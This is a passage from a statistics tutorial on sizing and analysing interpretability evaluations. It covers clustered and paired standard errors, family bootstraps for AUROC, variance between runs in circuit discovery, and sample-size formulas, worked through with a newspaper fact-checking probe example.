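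A high *r* doesn't always call for a correction. Qiu also grouped the maths problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, and found an *r* of 0.40. Naive intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample came from a different mix of these groups, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix. Grouping matters if a new sample would bring new groups, as it does for a newspaper that checks facts about new towns.

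### Five facts by hand

Suppose we test two probes, A and B, on four versions of each of five facts. A real study would need far more facts, but using five keeps the arithmetic short.

| Fact | A: correct out of 4 | B: correct out of 4 | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 75% | 55% | 0.20 |

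Probe A gets 15 of 20 items right. The naive variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 20, or 0.0094, and its square root gives a standard error of 9.7 percentage points.

For Miller's formula, each correct answer is 0.25 above A's average and each wrong answer is 0.75 below it. Each of the first three facts has 12 ordered pairs, and each pair adds 0.25 × 0.25, so each fact contributes 0.75. Fact 4, with two right and two wrong, contributes −0.25, and fact 5 contributes 2.25. The total is 4.25, which divided by 20² gives 0.0106. The variance is therefore 0.0094 + 0.0106 = 0.02, and the standard error is 14.1 points.

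An easier way is to average the items within each fact, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and treat these five averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.354, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 15.8 percentage points.

The two answers differ because the ordinary standard deviation divides by the number of families minus one, and Miller's formula does not make this adjustment. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes the version economists use most. For a simple average, it multiplies the clustered variance by *k*/(*k* − 1). Here that factor is 5/4, which gives exactly 15.8 points. With DROP's 588 passages, the adjustment makes no practical difference.

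### Comparing two methods on the same families

Probe B's family averages have a standard error of 18.4 points. If probes A and B had been tested on different facts, the standard error of their difference would be √(15.8² + 18.4²), or about 24 points, and a 20-point lead would be weak evidence that one probe is better.

But both methods ran on the same facts, and both did poorly on facts 4 and 5. Subtracting B's average from A's within each fact removes this shared difficulty. The mean of the five differences has a standard error of only 5 points. Whenever two methods run on the same families, the standard error should be calculated from one difference per family. A sample-size formula for planning a comparison also uses the variance of these differences.

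Miller illustrates the steps with two fictional models that score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM:

- Ignoring both the grouping and the pairing gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference and an interval from −5.0 to −0.4, which looks like a clear win for the second model.
- Allowing for the ten translations of each problem widens the interval to between −7.0 and 1.6.
- Pairing the scores as well narrows it to between −6.1 and 0.7, so the difference could still be noise.

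The gain from pairing is usually smaller than in the five-fact example. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* also compares six real models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. For the best and worst models, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from 1.6 to 1.3 points, the same reduction as adding nearly 60% more questions. If one method tends to do well on the questions where the other does badly, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one but is still correct.

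Pairing does not correct for multiple comparisons. In the same paper's simulation of four equally good models, 19% of runs had a false difference in at least one of the six pairwise tests. Dividing the significance threshold by six reduced this to 4%. The same problem arises when a study compares a probe at many layers.

### Families of different sizes

When families differ in size, averaging over items and averaging over families can give different scores. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, made up of 39 facts with four versions each and one famous fact with 44. If a probe gets all 44 versions of the famous fact right and 70% of the other items, its item average is 76.6% and its family average is 70.8%. If it gets all 44 wrong instead, the averages are 54.6% and 68.3%. The famous fact can therefore move the item average by 22 points but the family average by only 2.5.

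Both averages are valid, and the choice between them depends on how the probe will be used. A newspaper that wants to know how the probe does on a new fact should weight facts equally, but a website that checks every incoming sentence, and sees the famous fact in 44 of every 200, should weight sentences equally. The researcher has to choose before seeing the scores, because the difference between the two averages can easily exceed the difference between two methods.

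The standard error must match the choice of weighting. If each family gets equal weight, the standard error is still computed from the family averages. If each item gets equal weight, Miller's formula still works, but the *m* in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of items. In this example, *m* is 12.8 rather than the average family size of 5, so with an *r* of 0.5 the design effect is 6.9 rather than 3.

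Recalculating the score with each family left out in turn shows how much the result depends on any one family. If leaving one out changes the score a lot, readers should know. The recalculated scores also give a jackknife standard error, which is the square root of (*k* − 1)/*k* times the sum of their squared differences from the full score, where *k* is the number of families. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested jackknife-based methods on 50 groups whose sizes followed company registrations in US states, where Delaware is far larger than most, and found them remarkably robust to the unequal sizes.

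Sometimes it's unclear how large the families should be, for instance whether to group items by fact or by town. MacKinnon and colleagues report that grouping too finely leads to many false positives. Grouping too coarsely wastes data and can also cause false positives when few groups remain. They describe a cautious rule of calculating the standard error both ways and using the larger.

### When there are few families

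With few families, a clustered standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. One correction is the factor *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of families. A standard error computed from family averages already includes this factor. A second correction is to replace the 1.96 in a 95% interval with the larger multiplier from the t distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error.

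The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a false difference if neither correction were applied, assuming equal family sizes and normally distributed family averages.

| Families | Correct multiplier | False positives with neither correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 7% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 6% |

Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters from the economists Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), and give false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 clusters. Omitting the corrections would alone produce rates of 7% to 9% in that range. Fifty is not a sharp cutoff. With both corrections, 20 well-behaved families can be enough for a valid test, but very unequal families can make the test unreliable even when there are more than 50.

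The corrections don't help much when scores are close to 0% or 100%. For probe A, the corrected interval runs from 31% to 119%. If a probe gets every item right, the standard error is zero, and no multiplier will widen the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) document both problems on real benchmarks with 15 or 20 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, named for the central limit theorem, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions and small samples, the clustered intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

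Bowyer and colleagues found that only one of the methods they tried on grouped questions had the right coverage at every sample size. It was a Bayesian model in which each family has its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution that the model estimates. The comparison favours this method because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumes. When they simulated data from different distributions, Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

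Miller, by contrast, recommends the standard intervals. The two papers mostly concern benchmarks of different sizes, and Miller's advice is sound with 588 passages. Interpretability test sets with a few dozen families are closer to the small benchmarks that worry Bowyer and colleagues. If a probe gets every item in 12 families right, a cautious option is to count each family as a single success and use the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions. That interval runs from 76% to 100%.

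A paired comparison can also be done without a standard error. If two methods are equally good, each family's difference is as likely to favour one as the other. A sign-flip test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The software library *evalci* does this exactly for up to 12 differences. In the robot study, the probe's estimate changed too little in all 12 scenes, and only 2 of the 4,096 combinations are that extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.0005. For probes A and B, the p-value is 0.125, whereas a t test gives 0.016. With only five families, a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.06. The t test gives a lower one because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which five differences are too few to confirm.

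### Resampling families for AUROC

AUROC depends on how the probe ranks pairs of items, so a single item has no AUROC to put into Miller's formula. Averaging AUROC within families doesn't work either. In the bias-probe study by Hai and Li, every sentence about a profession has the same label, so a family contains no pairs with opposite labels to rank. When a family contains both labels, as the Hallinmere facts do, its AUROC measures whether the probe can tell true from false versions of one fact, but leaves out comparisons between different facts.

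The practical solution is a family bootstrap:

1. Draw as many families as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the items of each drawn family, and include them twice if the family was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the combined items.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

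For Hai and Li's 160 sentences, each redraw would contain 16 professions, each with its ten sentences. Drawing separately from male-dominated and female-dominated professions would keep both labels in every redraw. To compare two probes, one calculates both AUROCs on the same redraw and records the difference, which preserves the pairing. The probes stay fixed, so the interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

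The same procedure works for scores that aren't averages, such as the F1 score, which combines two error rates. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages but accepts it for more complicated scores like these.

A family bootstrap is unreliable when there are few families. Qiu tested it on ordinary accuracy, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With two software repositories, the figure was 53%. A redraw of two repositories contains the first one twice, the second one twice, or both, so the interval runs from one repository's average to the other's. It contains the true score only if one average is too high and the other too low, which happens about half the time. With a single repository, every redraw is the same, so the interval has zero width.

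For accuracy, Qiu got better results by taking *r* from other data and widening the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage was then between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples, including those from ten templates and from a single repository. AUROC has no such simple formula. With 10 or 20 families, a jackknife standard error with the t multiplier is a useful check. If the jackknife interval is much wider than the bootstrap interval, it is safer to report the jackknife interval.

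## Items, wordings and runs: three sources of variance in circuit discovery

A family bootstrap redraws the test families but keeps the fitted method fixed. Refitting the method on a fresh sample or with another random seed can change the score even when the test stays the same. Rewording the test items can change it too, so a pilot has to measure more than the differences between families. Three recent studies show how much more for circuit discovery, the search for the model components that carry out a task, by repeating the search many times under controlled changes.

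### New samples of the same prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: picking the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search on each resample, using the fast method EAP-IG.

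Circuits were compared with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

Paraphrasing therefore seems to matter less than resampling, but the averages cover different tasks, because the study has no paraphrases for verb agreement. Across the five combinations of model and task that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is even wider when the tasks are the same.

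Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. One of their eight combinations meets this threshold, but the threshold is strict for small circuits. Two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71. In one of the Llama models, seven variants of the search found between 3 and 33 connections.

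For planning a study, the spread in the score matters more than the overlap. Méloux and colleagues score a circuit by how often its answer differs from the full model's. Across the 100 resamples, this error rate had a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the model and task. Some of that variation may come from the prompts used to score the circuit rather than from the search.

### New sentence patterns

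In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three kinds of variance. They use the same three tasks, mainly with two GPT-2 and two Pythia models.

*Resampling variance* is the change in a circuit when the prompts are a new sample of the same kind. For each task, the study that introduced CEAP drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. Both methods average a gradient over small steps from an altered prompt to the original, but CEAP weights each step by how far the activation moved during it. Some of the variance between runs therefore comes from the search method. *Certified Circuits (2026)*, which works on image classification and leaves out borderline components, reports an average overlap of 0.973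 across 40 seeds. A pilot has to use the same method as the final study, or its estimate of this variance may be useless.

*Rephrasing variance* is the change in a circuit when the prompt template changes. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each prompt. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.80 for paraphrases in the earlier study, because Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from a whole dataset, which averages out much of what is peculiar to one prompt, and verb agreement is the task they didn't paraphrase.

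*Sample-wise variance* is the variation in a circuit's score from prompt to prompt. The score, called unfaithfulness, is calculated by dividing the circuit's effect on the answer by the full model's effect and measuring how far the ratio is from 1. If the full model shifts the answer's probability by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues show that extreme values mostly come from prompts where the full model has hardly any effect.

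A pilot that averages such ratios can give a very unreliable estimate. One value of 20 among 99 zeros produces a variance of about 4, and therefore a standard error of 0.2 with 100 prompts. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with tiny effects little weight. The researcher should choose between these methods before the pilot, because the variance of one score is a poor guide to the variance of another.

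### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Wu and colleagues think the circuit for a task varies, at least across templates. They argue that the model has redundant algorithms for one task, so a circuit that covers the whole task may be unattainable.

Most of their evidence is low overlap between circuits, but they also took the circuits found on two prompts and tested each on the other prompt. The first prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, where it favoured the right verb form by 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model. The first prompt's circuit failed on the second prompt, where it favoured the wrong form by 0.224, while the full model favoured the right one by 0.120.

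This shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not necessarily that it pushed the model in the opposite direction, as Wu and colleagues concluded. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from an altered prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The model would therefore also give that form if the circuit carried none of the relevant information.

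Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main task is pure copying. A prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten others and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixture. For each of the five conditions, they ran three searches, each with new words, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

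Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches of a band. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the prompts of another search in the same band, average accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its original value. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

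A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so they also trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in models trained to have them.

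Some of the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They may be right, but a common-word circuit still lacks something the model needs for rare words.

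Méloux and colleagues argue that unstable circuits would be expected if several circuits explain the data equally well, but that noise from a limited sample can also produce them. *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* provides evidence that the differing circuits are not interchangeable. On one model and one task, functional agreement between circuits found with different analytic choices was barely above chance (kappa = 0.015).

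The studies disagree less than they appear to because they change different things. New words in a fixed copying pattern leave the rule the same, but a new sentence template may change it. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb agrees with the first noun, but after "The teachers the parent" it agrees with the last. A model could well use different components for these two templates. Running the transfer test of Bayat Makou and colleagues on every pair of Wu and colleagues' templates would do much to settle whether components differ between templates.

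*CircuitSteer (2026)* found circuits from two samples of examples and used them for steering. The circuits' connections overlapped by 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on the other, but the standard deviation of the behavioural effect was only 0.011 and 0.003. Two samples are too few for a good estimate, but the result shows why overlap can't be used in place of the variance of the score. Barez and colleagues define agreement across seeds and consistency across paraphrases as separate measures, and a pilot needs equivalent measures of both for its own score.

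### A variance with three parts

Suppose a study compares a new method for finding circuits with an old one. The items are facts in several wordings, and each item's result is the new method's score minus the old one's. A run is one complete repetition of both searches on a fresh sample of fitting data, and every run faces the same test items. With *F* families, *m* wordings of each and *R* runs, the variance of the average difference is

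Vf/*F* + Vw/(*Fm*) + Vr/*R*.

- Vf is the variance between families: the new method has a bigger advantage on some facts than on others.
- Vw is the variance between wordings of the same fact.
- Vr is the variance between runs: a lucky sample of fitting data raises the difference on every item at once.

Each part of the variance is divided by its number of independent draws, which is *F* for facts, *Fm* for wordings and *R* for runs. The first two parts sum to the clustered variance from Miller's formula, written without the design effect.

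Take Vf = 0.03, Vw = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, so that Vr = 0.0009. The scores are shares from 0 to 1, and 0.03 is three percentage points. These are the standard errors:

| Families | Wordings of each | Standard error without the run part | Standard error with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

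More paraphrases shrink only the part with Vw, so 40 new facts help more than seven extra wordings of each old one.

The formula assumes that each fact has its own wordings. If all facts share the same *m* templates, and the new method does better on some templates than on others, the total variance also includes the variance between templates divided by *m*. Adding more facts doesn't reduce this term. The results on verb agreement suggest that it can be large.

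It also assumes that a run affects all facts equally. If a run's effect differs between facts, the variance has another term, divided by *FR*, which is usually small when there are many families.

### Estimating the parts from a pilot

The pilot needs at least two wordings of each fact and at least two runs, and it should score every item in every run. Both methods should use the same fitting data within a run, so that random variation common to both cancels out. Suppose the pilot has 10 facts, 4 wordings of each and 5 runs.

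1. *Runs.* Average the differences over all 40 items in each run. Suppose the five averages are 0.01, 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. Their variance is 0.0009, which is the estimate of Vr. The facts and wordings don't add to it because they are the same in every run.
2. *Wordings.* Average each item over the five runs. Calculate the variance among the four wordings of each fact, dividing by 3, and average the ten results. If this gives 0.04, that is Vw.
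3. *Families.* Average the four wordings of each fact and calculate the variance of the ten averages, dividing by 9. Suppose it is 0.04. Differences between wordings account for Vw/4 = 0.01 of this, so Vf is 0.03. If the subtraction gives a negative number, set Vf to zero.

An item's score can also vary from run to run by chance. This noise slightly inflates the estimate of Vr. The pilot averages over five runs, which removes most of the noise from Vw, so a final study with only one run will have a somewhat larger Vw than the pilot's estimate.

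With one wording of each fact, the second step is impossible. The variance between items would be 0.07, which could be a Vf of 0.03 plus a Vw of 0.04, or all Vf, or all Vw. With three wordings in the final study, the variance for each family would be 0.043 in the first case, 0.07 in the second and 0.023 in the third, and the required number of families would change in proportion.

A pilot with one run is more misleading because nothing in its data looks wrong. A lucky run raises all 40 differences by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the variance between items. The researcher sees a larger advantage for the new method and can't tell how much of it would appear again in a second run.

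"Seed" means different things in different papers. In *Explanation Multiplicity* the seed selects the prompts, whereas in *Certified Circuits* repeated runs use the same data and change only the random deletions that test each component. Repeating a search with new seeds on the same data does not measure the variance that comes from the choice of data. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' work, each draw changes both the search prompts and the test prompts, so the spread in accuracy between draws mixes run variance with item variance.

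### How many wordings to write

Suppose finding and checking a new fact costs five times as much as writing one wording. A family with *m* wordings then costs 5 + *m* units, so a fixed budget buys a number of families proportional to 1/(5 + *m*). Leaving out the runs, the variance is proportional to

(Vf + Vw/*m*) × (5 + *m*).

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on *m*. As *m* increases, Vf × *m* grows and 5 × Vw/*m* shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best *m* is the square root of 5 × Vw/Vf. Here that is √(5 × 0.04/0.03), or about 2.6, and the best whole number is 3.

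For the same budget, using 2 wordings per fact instead of 3 raises the variance by about 1%, and using 4 raises it by about 4%, so the exact number isn't critical within that range. Using 1 raises the variance by 21%, and using 10 raises it by 47%. If a program generates the facts, so that a new fact takes no more work than a new wording, the best number falls to about 1.2, and the final study should use one wording of each fact. The pilot still needs at least two wordings of each to estimate Vw.

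### The floor set by the number of runs

A study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for the power. Adding families can't bring the standard error below the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. In the example, that minimum is 0.03 with one run, so the study can't reliably detect differences below about 0.084. With five runs, the smallest difference it could reliably detect falls to about 0.038.

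If the minimum useful effect is 0.05, one or two runs can never be enough, because the smallest detectable effect with two runs is 0.059, however many families the study includes. Three runs lower this limit to 0.048, but reaching it would take a practically unlimited number of families. Templates that all families share create the same kind of limit. If results differed as much between templates as between runs, three shared templates would also limit the study to effects above 0.048.

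Adding families to a study with only one run can even make false findings more likely. Most analyses calculate the standard error from the test items alone. If the two methods are equally good on average, such an analysis with 40 families in 3 wordings would find a false difference in about 15% of studies instead of 5%. With 400 families, it would find one in 52%, because the interval narrows around a difference that comes from chance variation in the single run.

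Runs can take a lot of GPU time. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours for their 75 copying circuits, or roughly 10 hours each. They recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. But they chose five based on the statistical power to detect differences in overlap, so a study that compares scores has to calculate its own number from Vr.

A claim about a single trained probe can be tested without several runs. A newspaper that has bought one probe, for example, wants to know how that probe does on new facts, not how others from the same training method would do, so the run term drops out of the formula. The term is needed again when someone claims that one method for training probes, or for finding circuits, is better than another.

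## From pilot variance to the number of families

When a newspaper compares a probe it already owns with a cheap text check, only the variance between facts and between wordings matters. The newspaper can estimate that variance from a pilot and use it to calculate how many facts the comparison needs.

### The formula

Both methods score every item, and a family's difference is the average difference between their scores on the items about one fact. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these differences across families, *F* the number of families and *d* the minimum useful effect.

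1. The average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*F*.
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. If the true difference is *d*, the average lands above *d* minus 0.84 standard errors in 80% of studies.
4. For 80% power, the points in steps 2 and 3 must coincide, so *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*F*.

Solving for *F* gives

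*F* = (z for the error rate + z for power)² × *s*² / *d*².

With a 5% error rate and 80% power, the first factor is about 7.85.

Miller derives the same formula for independent questions. In Miller's example, the variance of the differences is 1/9 and the effect is 0.03, so the study needs 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. Miller takes this as a reason for new benchmarks to have at least 1,000 questions.

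The formula is right, but the variance of 1/9 appears to be a mistake. Miller assumes two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and their covariance is 1/24. The variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, so the study needs only 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third.

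For grouped questions, Miller still counts questions but replaces the variance with a clustered one. Counting families gives the same answer with less arithmetic.

### 126 families or 55

Suppose the newspaper's pilot gives the same variances as the circuit example, Vf = 0.03 between facts and Vw = 0.04 between wordings. With four wordings of each fact, *s*² is 0.03 + 0.04/4 = 0.04, so *s* is 0.20. The minimum useful effect is five percentage points, or 0.05. The newspaper therefore needs 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.0025 = 125.6 families, which rounds up to 126. Using the t distribution instead of the normal one raises this to about 128. If the exclusion rules are likely to remove a tenth of the facts, the newspaper should write 143 families.

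Treating items as independent makes the sample too small. The variance of a single item's difference is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, for which the formula gives 220 items, or four wordings of each of 55 facts. With 55 facts, the true power to detect a five-point lead is only about 46%.

That figure applies when the final analysis calculates the standard error from families. If the analysis also treats items as independent, it detects a five-point lead 71% of the time, but it finds a difference 19% of the time when the methods are equally good.

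The number of wordings affects the answer less than one might hope. In the costs below, a new fact is again assumed to cost five times as much as one wording.

| Wordings per fact | *s*² | Families | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 220 | 220 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 157 | 314 | 1,099 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 137 | 411 | 1,096 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 126 | 504 | 1,134 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 110 | 880 | 1,430 |

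Even with unlimited wordings, *s*² can't fall below 0.03, so the study can't manage with fewer than 95 families.

### Choosing the minimum useful effect

Halving *d* quadruples the number of families, so no other input matters as much. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends setting *d* to the smallest change that would alter the decision and writing it down before seeing the results. Anyone who chooses *d* afterwards may be tempted to decide that the observed difference is large enough to matter.

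Suppose the newspaper checks 10,000 sentences a month, using the probe instead of the text check adds a monthly cost equal to 100 hours of an editor's pay, and each wrong verdict wastes 12 minutes of an editor's time. The probe must then avoid 500 wrong verdicts a month to break even, so the newspaper's threshold is 5% of sentences.

This calculation counts all wrong verdicts equally. Suppose a false alarm takes 12 minutes to deal with, but a missed error takes two hours because the newspaper has to print a correction. A probe that raises 600 fewer false alarms and misses 60 more errors is then 5.4 points more accurate but saves no time. The newspaper should therefore score each item by the time lost on it. The minimum useful effect becomes 100 hours divided by 10,000 sentences, or 36 seconds per sentence, and the pilot has to estimate *s* in seconds too.

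The probe should also be compared with the best cheap alternative. If a probe is right about 80% of the time and always gets all wordings of a fact right or all wrong, then by the formula only about 14 facts are needed to show that it beats guessing. That result is useless to a newspaper whose text check is right 78% of the time. If *s* is 0.20, detecting a two-point lead over the text check would take 785 facts, and the newspaper has no reason to pay for them, since two points wouldn't make it switch. In the study of reasoning failures, probes likewise had to beat the best method without activations by 0.05.

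The newspaper also chooses the error rate and the power. If switching to a useless probe would be expensive, it might use a 1% error rate, which raises the number of families needed from 126 to 187. If missing a good probe would be worse, it might use 90% power instead, which requires 169 families.

A study that reports several comparisons needs enough families for the comparison that requires the most. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often plan for the main effect and then report smaller ones. Suppose the newspaper also wants to know whether the probe's lead is larger for small towns than for cities, with half the facts about each. The standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall lead, so detecting a five-point difference between the two leads takes about 500 facts, and detecting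 a 2.5-point difference takes about 2,000.

### Sizing from the pilot's effect

Many researchers put the difference they saw in the pilot into the formula instead of the minimum useful effect. Pan and Pan (2026) did this in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which studies whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answer. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the new answer reflected the change. They measured how much the score rises when they count only the problems a model first solved correctly, as some published studies do.

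For GLM-5.3, a pilot with 100 problems gave a gap of 8.8 percentage points, and the projection from the pilot was that about 400 problems would give 80% power. The later run used 1,000 problems and gave a gap of 7.4 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 10.4.

The projection turned out well, but the pilot was weak evidence for it because its interval for the gap ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. About 85 problems would have been enough if the true gap had been 19.1 points, but no number would have been enough if it had been zero. Running 1,000 problems instead of 400 also left a wide margin for error.

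The results for DeepSeek-v4-flash are less secure. The pilot gap was 3.8 points, which projected to a sample of about 1,800 problems, but the study used 300. It found a gap of 6.0 points (p = 0.046). With 300 problems, a gap had to be at least about 5.8 points to be significant. If the true gap were 3.8 points, the study would have had about 21% power, and any significant result in the right direction would have overstated the gap by at least half.

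Sizing each study by its own pilot also tends to allocate problems poorly across models. GLM-5.3, which had the largest of these pilot gaps, got 1,000 problems. GLM-5.2 had a pilot gap of 1.6 points and a projected need for more than 5,000 problems, but its reported result comes from 100. Using the same minimum useful gap for every model would have made the sample sizes more similar. For a gap of five points, the interval for GLM-5.3 implies about 750 problems, regardless of its pilot result.

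Gelman and colleagues use an invented medical pilot to show the danger of choosing a sample size from a pilot's estimated effect. Of 100 treated patients, 94 survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated ones. The estimated effect is 0.04, but its standard error is also 0.04, so the data are consistent with effects from −0.04 to 0.12. If the true effect is 0.01, the main study needs 16 times as many patients as it would for an effect of 0.04. A study planned for 0.04 would have only about 11% power.

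The newspaper could make the same mistake. Suppose the probe's true lead is 0.05 but the pilot happens to show 0.10. The formula then gives 32 families instead of 126, and the power to detect the true lead is only 29%. With 32 families, an observed lead has to be at least 0.069 to be significant, so the study will either miss the true lead or exaggerate it.

In a pilot with 10 facts in four wordings each, the standard error of the lead is 0.063, so about one pilot in five would show a lead of 0.10 or more by luck. Just as many would show no lead, and the newspaper might then abandon a useful probe. Researchers who continue only after an encouraging pilot will therefore plan too small a study more often than they would by chance alone.

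Jarmak describes an even larger drop in a test of coding agents. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, mainly because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero. A study sized to detect the first overall lead would need about 240 times as many tasks to detect the second.

The pilot's variance is uncertain, as its effect is, but it is safer to use because researchers can often check it against other knowledge. Gelman and colleagues note that the standard deviation is often easier to guess in advance than the effect. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of the difference between two methods' scores on an item is the share of items on which exactly one method is right, minus the square of the average difference. The newspaper's 0.07 therefore means its two methods disagree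 on roughly 7% of items. If the probe and the text check disagreed on 25% of the items in some earlier test, 0.07 would be implausibly low, and the study would need many more facts.

The expected effect still matters when deciding whether to run a study. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect in cases where a treatment works as intended. They then assume that the treatment does nothing in half of all cases and works half as well on average in the others, so the overall average is a quarter of the starting figure. On that assumption, a probe that is 20 points better on the facts that suit it would be five points better overall. They offer this rule for direct interventions in medicine and social science, and probes may behave differently. But if even a generous guess is only one point, the newspaper can decide against the study before writing 126 facts.

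### The smallest effect a study can detect

Often the number of families is fixed. The formula can then be rearranged to give the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that the study can detect with 80% power. It equals 2.8 × *s*/√*F*, or about nine points with 40 facts and an *s* of 0.20. The newspaper's minimum useful effect doesn't depend on this number. If five points matter and only 40 facts exist, the study will probably be inconclusive. In such cases, Jarmak advises narrowing the claim or withholding a verdict before paying for the run.

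Sampling more answers per item is sometimes better than adding families. When a method writes text, as a steered model does, its score on an item also varies from answer to answer, and averaging several answers reduces this variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller calculated this reduction from assumed variances, including the doubtful 1/9, although Jarmak calls it measured.

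In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) requires the calculation before any large run. The paper collects measurement failures from a research programme on why language models refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests that differed in harmful content and measured the change in the model's tendency to refuse. The average change in OLMo was −0.083, while the changes in Llama had a standard deviation of 0.31 and no consistent sign.

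Repeating the Llama experiment with more pairs would not have given a precise enough estimate. By the sample-size formula, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect a change as large as OLMo's, but Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its tendency to refuse had almost no room to rise. The quantity of interest was also a ratio with the change in refusal in its denominator, and its interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from the saved measurements that no feasible number of pairs would narrow this interval enough, and switched to removing harmful content, where the outcome could still change.

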